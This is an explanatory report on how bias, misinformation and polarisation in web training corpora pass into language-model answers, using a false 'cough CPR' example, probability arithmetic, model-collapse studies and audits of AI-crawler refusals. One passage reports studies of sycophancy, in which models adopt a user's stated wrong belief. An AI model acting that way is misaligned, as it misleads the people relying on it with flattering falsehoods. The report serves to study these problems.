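# How bias, misinformation and polarisation in training data reach the text that AI models write, and the risks to public safety

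## Training data, and what it means for a skew to be passed on

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, which is a collection of trillions of words of text, mostly from public web pages. Those pages give an uneven picture of people, opinions and facts, because some groups write far more of them than others and some pages contain stereotypes, false claims or propaganda. A skew is any systematic difference between a corpus and a stated reference, such as the make-up of the population or the state of expert knowledge. Propagation is the reappearance of that skew in text that the model writes. It is hard to establish because a chatbot can give a stereotyped or false answer for reasons that have little to do with its corpus.

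### From web pages to an answer

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the corpus for its Olmo 3 models. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a free archive of automatically collected web pages, using 104 snapshots that ran to the end of 2024. Filters removed spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. The same text often appears in many places on the web, so the team then deleted copies, which left 9.7 billion documents. If thousands of people had pasted the same health warning unchanged, this step would reduce it to a few copies, but reworded versions would remain.

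The team then sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. Quality here means only how closely a page resembles a set of sample texts, including chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions, as scored by a small program. Pages from the better tiers appear more often in the final corpus. To choose the balance of topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and worked out which mixture would score best on test tasks. This sharply raised the share of science and software pages. The finished corpus has 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Web pages make up 76.1% of it, academic documents 13.6%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together 0.04%. These steps do not include checking the claims on a page against a reliable source.

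The rest of the process is easiest to follow with one question, whether coughing hard can stop a heart attack. It cannot, and anyone with chest pain should call an ambulance. *Why 'cough CPR' doesn't work (and what to do instead)* (Armas, 2025), an article for the American Heart Association, reports that a review for the association's 2023 guidelines found no research on the method. The idea may come from hospitals, where staff sometimes coach a patient with a sudden abnormal heartbeat to cough for a few seconds until treatment starts. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact date the claim to 1999 at the latest in *Myth that coughing hard can help during a heart attack recirculates online*, and they were still correcting it in *Coughing hard won't save you from a heart attack if you're alone* (2025). A large web corpus will almost certainly contain both the false advice and the corrections.

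In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token across the whole corpus and is adjusted to reduce its errors. The text carries no labels for true and false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, so a fluent falsehood counts as a good example of writing. This stage produces a base model, which continues the question about coughing in whatever way the corpus makes likely. That could be the false advice, a correction or another quiz question. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong and put them to the models of the day. GPT-3, a base model OpenAI released in 2020, replied that coughing can help stop a heart attack.

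Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. An Olmo 3 model first learns to imitate example answers, then learns from pairs in which one answer is better than the other, and finally trains on tasks where its answers are scored. Other developers also use ratings from people. The model now answers the question about coughing directly. Its answer is probably also better, because post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

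Many chatbots add retrieval, in which the system searches the web when the user asks a question, places the pages it finds in the model's input, and has the model write its answer from them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives Bing Chat, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity as examples. Retrieval involves no training. The answer should be right if the heart association's page is in the input, but it may well be wrong if an old Facebook post is there instead, whatever the training corpus contained.

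### Social bias, misinformation and polarisation

Before today's chatbots, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that models would pass on the faults of web text. They argued that a bigger web corpus is not automatically more diverse, because the range of voices narrows at every step. Young people and people in rich countries have more access to the internet. Harassment drives some groups off large sites and onto small ones that crawlers are less likely to find. Filters narrow the range again. OpenAI took the corpus for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to, at a time when 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, it kept the web pages that most resembled the GPT-2 corpus, plus Wikipedia and books. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had measured what else this filter removed, so their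 case was stronger on the direction of the skew than on its size.

Later that year, a survey led by the company DeepMind, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), listed 21 risks. It attributed stereotypes largely to the choice of corpus, and misinformation partly to the learning method, which is poor at distinguishing correct statements from incorrect ones.

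Social bias is a systematic difference in how text describes or treats groups of people. The British government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, gives the example of assuming that doctors are men and nurses are women. A corpus is biased in this sense if it refers to doctors as "he" much more often than the profession's make-up would predict, though a single sentence about a male doctor is not.

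Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The advice about coughing is misinformation, even though most people who forward it presumably mean well.

Polarisation is the separation of opinion into opposed camps, and it can describe a corpus or the people who read a model's answers. In a collection of forum posts about immigration, for example, nearly every writer might want either closed or open borders, while most of the public wants something in between. That corpus is polarised even if the two camps are equally large, and it is also slanted if one camp wrote nine posts in ten. Readers polarise when their opinions move further apart, which a polarised corpus might or might not cause.

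All three definitions depend on a reference, and people disagree about which one to use. Suppose women make up 45% of a country's doctors, and "she" appears in 30% of the sentences about doctors in a corpus. The skew is 15 percentage points when measured against the profession and 20 when measured against an even balance. A developer who corrected the corpus to 45% would match the profession but still fall short of an even balance. For factual claims the usual reference is expert consensus, which can differ from what the public believes. If a quarter of the public believed in coughing as a treatment for a heart attack, a corpus in which a quarter of the relevant pages recommended it would represent the public accurately but still contain dangerous advice. An even balance makes some sense for a dispute over values, such as how much to tax inheritance, but it makes no sense for advice on treating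 a heart attack.

Researchers still have to choose a reference to measure bias against. Bender and colleagues compared the web with the general population. Lin and colleagues used a standard of truth close to that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, so they counted claims that hold only within a tradition, such as astrology, as false. An outside checker reviewed 100 of their questions and disagreed with 7% of the official answers, which Lin and colleagues attributed partly to the checker's own mistakes. Measures of fair treatment also conflict. According to *AI Insights*, a system that distributes outcomes equally across groups will often fail a test for equal error rates. Two studies of the same model can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making an error, so readers need to know which reference a study used to interpret its finding of "bias".

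### One false answer, five possible causes

If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to cough hard, the obvious explanation is propagation: the advice was in the training data and the model repeats it. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is highly probable given the training text. To test whether their questions had merely confused the models, they reworded the questions, and the scores hardly changed. When they altered one to three words so that a question kept its form but no longer touched on a misconception, the largest models did well. Larger models were also generally less truthful than small ones on the original questions, which fits imitation, since a larger model learns its training text more thoroughly.

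A more direct check is to search the training data. Liu and colleagues built a tool that takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute's models and finds every long passage in it that also appears word for word in the training data. The search covers some 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about four and a half seconds. They warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A claim as common as the one about coughing will match some document whether or not that document influenced the answer, and the search misses paraphrases. Outsiders cannot run this search for most commercial models, because the training data are secret.

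Hallucination is different, although people often use the word for any false answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for text that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input. By that definition, the advice to cough is on its own a factual error but not a hallucination, because many documents support it. If the chatbot added that a clinical trial had found eleven coughs a minute to be the best rate, and no such trial appeared in the corpus, that would be a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any plausible falsehood, but they too treat errors copied from the corpus as a separate cause. They prove that a base model will make some errors even when every statement in its corpus is true. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

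Repeating a question can help show whether a model is inventing its answer. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* distinguishes arbitrary errors of this kind, which change from run to run, from the consistent errors of a model that has learned a common misconception. The figure of eleven coughs a minute should therefore change on another try, perhaps to nine or fifteen, while the advice to cough should stay the same. The test is less reliable when the corpus itself is divided, because a model that has learned both the myth and its correction may also alternate between them. Only a search of the corpus can then distinguish this from invention.

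The advice could also come from post-training. Perhaps the person who wrote the example answers believed that coughing helps, or raters preferred replies that gave a frightened user something to do. Researchers can test this by putting the question to both the base model and the finished assistant. If only the assistant recommends coughing, the advice came from post-training. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) used this comparison to trace a pro-Chinese slant to post-training. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) followed the smaller Olmo 3 model through every stage and found that its overall measure of bias rose from 17.8% after pre-training to 35.8% after training on the example answers and 51.5% at the end.

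Other biases seem to start earlier. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of human-like errors of judgement, swapped the post-training data between models and found that each model's pattern of errors still depended mainly on its pre-training. The stage responsible therefore seems to vary from bias to bias. The comparison between stages also assumes that a base model has seen only ordinary text, which is often untrue. For example, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of Olmo 3's base training.

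If the chatbot searches the web, the error may come from a page it fetched. A model that would correctly describe coughing as useless without the search might still summarise a page that recommends it. Someone who controls the system can easily test this by turning the search off, or replacing the page with the heart association's, and asking again. An ordinary user can only open the cited links and check whether they contain the advice.

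Finally, the claim may have come from the user. Someone who writes "I'm sure coughing stops a heart attack, so how hard should I do it?" may get instructions from a model that would have answered a neutral question correctly. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a plain statement of opinion, such as "I believe the answer is X", led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

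The test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's stated belief and count the answers that change. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) let models answer "uncertain" as well as yes or no. It counted a move from a correct or uncertain answer to the user's wrong one as a sign of sycophancy, and kept moves from correct to uncertain separate. The model's original answer matters because, as the title of *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) suggests, a model may give way for lack of a firm answer of its own. In that case, conflicting evidence in the training data may be part of the cause.

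Theory, together with counts of what corpora contain, can show that a model had a skew to learn from and should be expected to repeat it. Training experiments can show that the skew changes the model's answers. Tests of released systems can show what answers users receive, but seldom why. Experiments on people can show whether such answers change what readers believe or do, and reported incidents can show that harm has occurred, but not how often.

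## Why a text predictor reproduces the proportions of its data, and when it exaggerates them

Pre-training adjusts a model to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in the corpus. Each token carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai and colleagues write in this form, where x is a text from the corpus and q(x) is the model's probability for it:

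L(q) = average of −log q(x) over the corpus

Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that begin "The doctor said that", and the next word is "he" in 70% of them and "she" in 30%. If the model gives "he" a probability of q, its average loss on that word is:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at exactly q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.611. The loss would be 0.693 for a model that treated the two words as equally likely, and 0.765 for one that gave "he" a probability of 90%.

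The same holds for any opening and any number of possible next words. If word y follows a given opening with frequency p(y) in the corpus, and a model gives it probability q(y), the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The model with the lowest loss therefore gives each word a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus after that opening, regardless of the share of women among real doctors.

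Most answers are longer than one word, and people can phrase the same answer in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models' probabilities are still reliable for meanings rather than exact words. They put trivia and mathematics questions to models from four families, drew 50 answers to each question and grouped the answers by meaning. They call a model calibrated if, among the questions where its most common answer makes up 70% of the draws, that answer is right 70% of the time. Nearly all the base models were calibrated when they answered directly, including some with under a billion adjustable numbers. The researchers propose that if a model were right only 60% of the time when its most common answer made up 70% of the draws, it could lower its loss by giving those answers less probability, and training should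 make such an easy improvement.

This is good evidence that base models learn the proportions of different answers in their data, as well as which answer is most common. But the result is an average over questions with known answers, so it does not show that a model matches the corpus on any particular disputed question. Showing that would require counting how often each position on that question appears in the corpus.

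### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

A model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software then uses those probabilities to pick one. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which changes how often each word is picked without changing what the model has learned. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30% when referring to a doctor, its answers keep those proportions at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, which gives 0.49 and 0.09, or 84.5% and 15.5% after rescaling. If the software always picks the most likely word, the doctor is "he" in every answer.

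*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example with photographs of women in medical clothing. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes the nurses from the doctors. A program that picks the more likely label therefore labels them all nurses. The paper also cites a real case in which 67% of the cooking pictures in a collection had the label "female", and a model trained on the collection gave that label to 84% of them.

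Exaggeration can favour a minority view, because the software chooses one token at a time. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer the question about coughing and heart attacks reject the idea, in three equally common wordings with different first words, and the other 30% begin with "Yes". Each rejection's first word then has a probability of about 23%, so software that always picks the most likely first word will write "Yes". At a temperature of 0.5, the share of answers that reject the idea falls from 70% to about 64%.

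Reward training can shift the proportions further. In a common method, a program scores whole answers, often after learning from human ratings, and training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. A large β keeps the model close to the base model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative to zero for each answer makes the logarithm of its new probability equal to the logarithm of the old one, plus reward/β, plus a constant. For two answers this means:

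new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap/β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

If answers with "he" score one β higher than answers with "she", the odds of 7 to 3 grow by a factor of 2.718, and the share of "he" rises from 70% to about 86%. If they score one β lower, the share falls to about 46%. If the scores are equal, it stays at 70%, so post-training can leave a skew from the corpus intact because nobody thought to score it.

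Even raters who have a view may not change the model much. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses the case where the reward reflects people's choices between two answers. Each answer's new share is then proportional to its share in the base model multiplied by the share of raters who prefer it. If raters were evenly divided, the doctor would stay at 70/30. Suppose instead that the base model gave one answer 99% of the time and the other 1%. If 60% of raters preferred the rarer answer, its share would rise only to about 1.5%.

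Test scoring also gives developers an incentive to sharpen a model's output, so that it favours the most likely answer more than the data does. Suppose "he" is correct for 70% of a set of test questions that the model cannot tell apart. Always answering "he" scores 70%, while answering in a 70:30 proportion scores 58% on average (0.7² + 0.3²), and "I don't know" usually scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

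### One model, two camps

A corpus that contains two hostile camps does not produce a model with one moderate opinion. What the model writes depends on which camp's text the question resembles:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(source | question) × p(answer | question, source)

The sum has one term for each group of writers in the corpus. Suppose camp A, which favours immigration, writes 80% of the text on the subject and states in 10% of its texts that immigration lowers wages. Camp B, which opposes immigration, writes the other 20% and makes the claim in 90% of its texts. Asked a neutral question, the model makes the claim in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of its answers, which matches neither camp's rate.

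Suppose the question contains a phrase that camp B uses 16 times as often as camp A. Camp B's share of the matching text rises from 20% to 80%, and the claim appears in 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 74% of answers. Two people who ask about the same fact in their own side's vocabulary can therefore get mostly opposite answers, even if neither states an opinion. A low temperature widens the gap. At a temperature of 0.5, the rates of 26% and 74% become about 11% and 89%, and if the model always gives the most likely answer, they become 0% and 100%.

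The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds for any corpus and any way of dividing its writers into camps. A model that has learned the corpus well must behave as the formula describes, but it does not have to represent the camps separately internally.

Training data also includes fiction, and some of GPT-3's answers seem to mix it with fact. When Lin and colleagues asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire, it recommended inviting them in and staking them. Instructions at the start of the input also changed how truthful GPT-3's answers were, as one would expect if the instructions made the input look more like careful writing.

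### Where real models depart from the arithmetic

The 70% in these examples is a share of the training text after filtering and reweighting, which may differ greatly from the share on the web. A developer that doubles the weight of academic pages changes the proportions the model learns. Training also stops short of the lowest possible loss. Kalai and colleagues point out that matching the corpus distribution perfectly would take a prohibitive amount of data. The match is presumably worst for views that few people write down. They also list questions unlike anything in the corpus as a cause of error, since the loss does little to constrain the model's answers to them.

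Post-training weakens the link further. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated, as expected, since both were trained with the same cross-entropy loss. The third version, which was also trained on preferences between answers, was much worse calibrated. When the post-trained models they tested were miscalibrated, they were usually overconfident, meaning that their most common answer made up a larger share of the samples than its accuracy justified.

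Written reasoning also breaks the pattern, because the argument for calibration requires that a model can predict its own answer before it starts writing, which it cannot do on a hard problem. When base models worked through school mathematics step by step, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the sampled answers than its accuracy would suggest. Many current models reason before they answer, so the simple 70/30 prediction applies to them only loosely.

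The reward formula gives the ideal result, in which equally good answers keep their old proportions, but a real model may be unable to represent that result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, when β is small, training drifts towards a model that repeats only a few acceptable answers. The argument is theoretical and illustrated with a toy model. If it holds for large models, reward training could erase a minority view from a model's answers even if no rater had marked it down.

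### Falsehoods from imitation, and errors from clean text

The best-known early evidence on false claims comes from the TruthfulQA test. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the best model they tested, a version of GPT-3 instructed to be helpful, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Truthfulness could fall sharply as models got larger. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you cannot see anything in it, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

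Lin and colleagues contrast this with GPT-3's answer to 1,241 × 123, which was 14,812 instead of 152,643. Hardly anyone writes that wrong answer, so a larger model should make fewer mistakes of this kind even as it repeats more superstitions.

Two features of the test push the failure rate up. For 437 of the 817 questions, the team first tried candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly. This filtering cannot fully explain why larger models did worse, because GPT-Neo/J also got worse with size and was not used to choose the questions. The main results also come from always selecting the most likely next word, so a misconception with a narrow lead in the model's probabilities would have appeared every time. The 58% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the training data was false.

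The trend with size is now mostly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues expected that training models to do something other than imitate text would help more than making them larger. In their later results, newer models, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored better but still well below humans. The mechanism still operates in pre-training, but most users now see answers from post-trained models, which repeat fewer misconceptions.

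Cleaning the corpus would not remove every falsehood. To prove this in 2025, Kalai and colleagues turned the language model into a judge of true and false. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from an error-free corpus and half are random errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They show that:

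error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (valid statements/possible errors) − δ

For birthdays the middle term is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. It should be small after pre-training, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss. This leaves the judging errors as the main term. If nothing in the corpus reveals a person's birthday, no judge can pick out the right date, so the model must make mistakes when it gives a date.

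A model could avoid all such mistakes by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict text very badly. Training a model to match its corpus produces these errors.

An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), covered a simpler case without questions or refusals. It also found no statistical reason for pre-training to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds that models rarely get national capitals wrong, since every capital appears many times.

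Missing facts and a skewed corpus can both shape the same answer. When a model invents a biography for an obscure surgeon, it has no facts about that person, so it presumably falls back on what is common in the corpus, such as calling a surgeon "he".

### When generated text returns to the corpus

Once people publish a model's answers, later models can learn from them, and any exaggeration can compound. Take the doctor again, and suppose each new model trains only on the previous model's output at a temperature of 0.5. The share of "he" in the training text goes from 70% to 84.5% and then 96.7%. Other ways of assembling the corpus slow this down:

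| Training text for each new model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 70% | 84.5% | 96.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| The original text plus an equal amount from every earlier model | 70% | 77.2% | 82.2% | 85.5% | towards 100%, slowly |
| Half human text, half the previous model's output | 70% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.4% | about 83% |

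At a temperature of 1, sampling doesn't systematically raise or lower a view's share, but rare views can still vanish by chance. If one text in a thousand expresses some view, a sample of a thousand texts will miss it about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample cannot recover it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the resulting decline model collapse. They prove that in a simple version, where each round uses only generated data, the data eventually shrink to a single repeated value. They also note that rare items often concern marginalised groups.

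The researchers trained a small model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own continuations. Its performance worsened over the rounds. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation of the model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed in 10% of the original text each round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most likely passage, so some of the decline may come from the same sharpening that low temperatures cause.

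Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text does not usually replace old text on the web. They trained a small model on children's stories, then trained a series of new models on generated stories, either discarding the original stories or keeping them alongside all the generated ones. When they discarded the originals, the models' error on those stories rose, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1. When they kept the originals, error stayed level or fell. The amount of text alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on equally large collections of purely generated text still got worse.

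They also proved that, for simple linear models, error stays below a fixed limit over any number of generations if new data are added to the old data instead of replacing them. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) puts that limit at about 1.645 times the first model's error.

This is a strong reply to the prediction that models will become useless, but a weaker reply to concerns about bias. The proof assumes that each model's output scatters randomly around what the model learned, but a low temperature shifts the output in the same direction every round, as the second row of the table shows. Average error is also an insensitive measure of skew. If the share of "he" drifts from 70% to 77.2%, the loss on human text rises only from 0.611 to 0.625. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major features such as gender,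 but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

Theorists still disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent model collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that some harm generally persists unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. *Model non-collapse* (2025) finds that, for estimating simple proportions, it is enough if the chance of drawing real samples in each batch never fades away. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that keeping earlier data while adding generated data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, even as the real share shrinks towards zero, but it also constructs artificial cases where collapse comes arbitrarily fast. Part of the dispute is over the definition of "collapse", because only some researchers count a permanent but limited loss.

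Taori and Hashimoto's result is more useful for studying bias, because it tracks skew directly and assumes people keep writing new text. If each model is at most δ more skewed than its training text, and each round adds m human examples and k generated ones, the skew grows by at most δ × (m + k)/m in total. If δ is two percentage points, that limit is four points when half the new text is human-written and ten points when a fifth is.

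They also retrained GPT-2 for 13 rounds, with models generating 80% of the new text. They counted quotation marks as a simple sign of repetitive writing. The average per passage rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled among likely words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Toxic language fell under beam search, from 14.5% of outputs to 11.5%, compared with 23% in the human text. Retraining on generated text can therefore reduce a fault that models already produce less often than people do. If assistants mostly reject the advice to cough, their answers should make that advice rarer in later training data.

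How much this matters depends on how much of the web is AI-generated. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share from 5.1 million pages in Common Crawl, correcting for the detection software's mistakes. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The share was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia and WordPress.org, and 27.5% on the least linked, which are mostly small businesses and personal pages. These figures include old pages, so the share among new pages is probably higher. The company Graphite, whose work Visokay and colleagues summarise, found that the AI-generated share of new English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly level from early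 2025 to early 2026.

If 24% of every new corpus were model output at a temperature of 0.5, and the rest had the original proportions, the share of "he" for the doctor in the example would settle at just under 75%, a noticeable drift but far from collapse. The real effect could be smaller, since the 24% includes human writing that a model only tidied up. It also depends on the developer's filters. Olmo 3's filter selects for pages that resemble a sample that includes chatbot conversations, so it might let in a larger share of generated text than a random crawl contains. A filter that selects for heavily linked sites would let in a smaller share.

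## What web corpora contain, and how it compares with what models say

The calculations in the previous section start from a known share, such as 70% "he". In a real corpus, researchers have to measure that share, and outsiders can do so only where the text is public. Nobody can read billions of pages, so researchers look at which sites the pages came from, search for keywords, or label a random sample. They increasingly use language models to do the labelling.

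### Whose writing survives the filters

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early audit of a web corpus, examined C4, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. C4 contains 365 million documents and was used to train older models such as Google's T5. The audit found that C4's largest single source was Google's patent site, which includes foreign patents machine-translated into English.

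To estimate where the writers lived, the team looked up the location of the web servers behind 175,000 pages. Just over half were in the United States. For every 1,000 American pages there were 34 from India, one from the Philippines and fewer than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a weak guide to where the writer lives, because a Nigerian newspaper, for example, may rent space in an American data centre. The real gap is therefore probably smaller.

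C4's makers also dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or sexual terms, including "sex". The audit found that this blocklist removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% fell into mainly sexual topics, and others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. When the researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", they judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be neither offensive nor sexual.

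They then sorted the documents by dialect, using a program trained on 60 million tweets and American census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in what the program labels Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were in White-aligned English and 0.07% in African American English.

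Restoring the documents that the blocklist removed would raise the African American share only to about 0.11%, so most of the shortage arose before the blocklist was applied or in the measurement itself. A Black lawyer's blog post in standard English counts as White-aligned, and a program trained on tweets may not recognise a dialect in longer documents. The removal rates are specific to C4's word list, and other corpora use other filters, so the audit is better evidence of what a crude filter can do than of what current models learn from.

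### Which sites turn AI crawlers away

A page can also be missing because its owner refused to share it. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) the owner wants to keep out. The file is only a request. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) described it as not legally enforceable. Some legal scholars have since argued that ignoring it may have legal consequences.

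Few sites refused AI crawlers until OpenAI announced its GPTBot crawler in August 2023. Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 sites that supply three public corpora. Among the largest sources, the share of news text from sites that completely shut out at least one AI-related crawler rose from 3% in 2023 to nearly 45% in April 2024.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared robots.txt files collected from 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. The labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff rate news sites for accuracy and political lean. Among the sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In archived copies of the files, the reputable share rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, and the misinformation share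 rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

Sites can also block a crawler by not sending it the page. When the researchers requested homepages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked the request. When they used the name of another Anthropic crawler, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The difference in access is therefore smaller than the difference in robots.txt rules, at least for ClaudeBot.

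Two larger studies found a similar pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites and found that 10.6% refused GPTBot, rising to 25.2% of the top thousand. They also examined 3,668 news outlets, again with labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets rated high for accuracy, 55.4% refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. The refusal rate was 58.0% for neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, covered 9,611 publishers and found that 47% of high-accuracy outlets restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of low-accuracy outlets.

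Zhu also compared how publishers treat two crawlers from the same company, one that collects training data and one that fetches pages for AI search. High-accuracy outlets were 18 percentage points more likely to restrict the training crawler than the search crawler, while for low-accuracy outlets the difference was 4 points. A chatbot that searches the web may therefore still read newspapers missing from its newer training data. The difference has narrowed since July 2024, when the network company Cloudflare introduced a one-click tool for blocking AI crawlers in general.

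The effect on a corpus could be large. Suppose 90 of every 100 news pages come from high-accuracy outlets and 10 from low-accuracy ones. If the outlets refuse GPTBot at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, and the refusals work, about 40 of the 90 high-accuracy pages remain and nearly all of the 10 low-accuracy ones. The low-accuracy share rises from 10% to 19%.

Real corpora should change less than this, because developers can keep text they collected before the refusals. In FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational pages, over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl's crawler. Some developers also pay for access. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but refuse others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. Such a deal restores good journalism to one company's data, but not to public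 corpora or the data of developers who cannot afford a deal.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked for a change in FineWeb, a large English corpus made from Common Crawl. The share of its text from "hyperpartisan" sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025, though they do not claim that refusals caused the rise. They count a site as hyperpartisan if mainly Democrats or mainly Republicans shared links to it on Twitter, whatever it publishes. Word pairs typical of the left-wing group include "grants" with "NIH" (the American medical research agency) and "student" with "Yale", and those of the right-wing group include "Jesus" with "God", so the category evidently includes universities and churches as well as political outlets. They found no fall in general quality, and the share of FineWeb that a scoring program rated as educational grew from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

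These studies show that reliable news is becoming harder to collect, which is a reason to expect worse training data. None of them measured a model's answers, so any effect on what chatbots write is still a guess.

### State media in the corpus and in search results

Refusals have affected state media more clearly. These are the news outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They used ratings from the State Media Monitor project to class each outlet as controlled, like China's Xinhua, or editorially independent, like the BBC.

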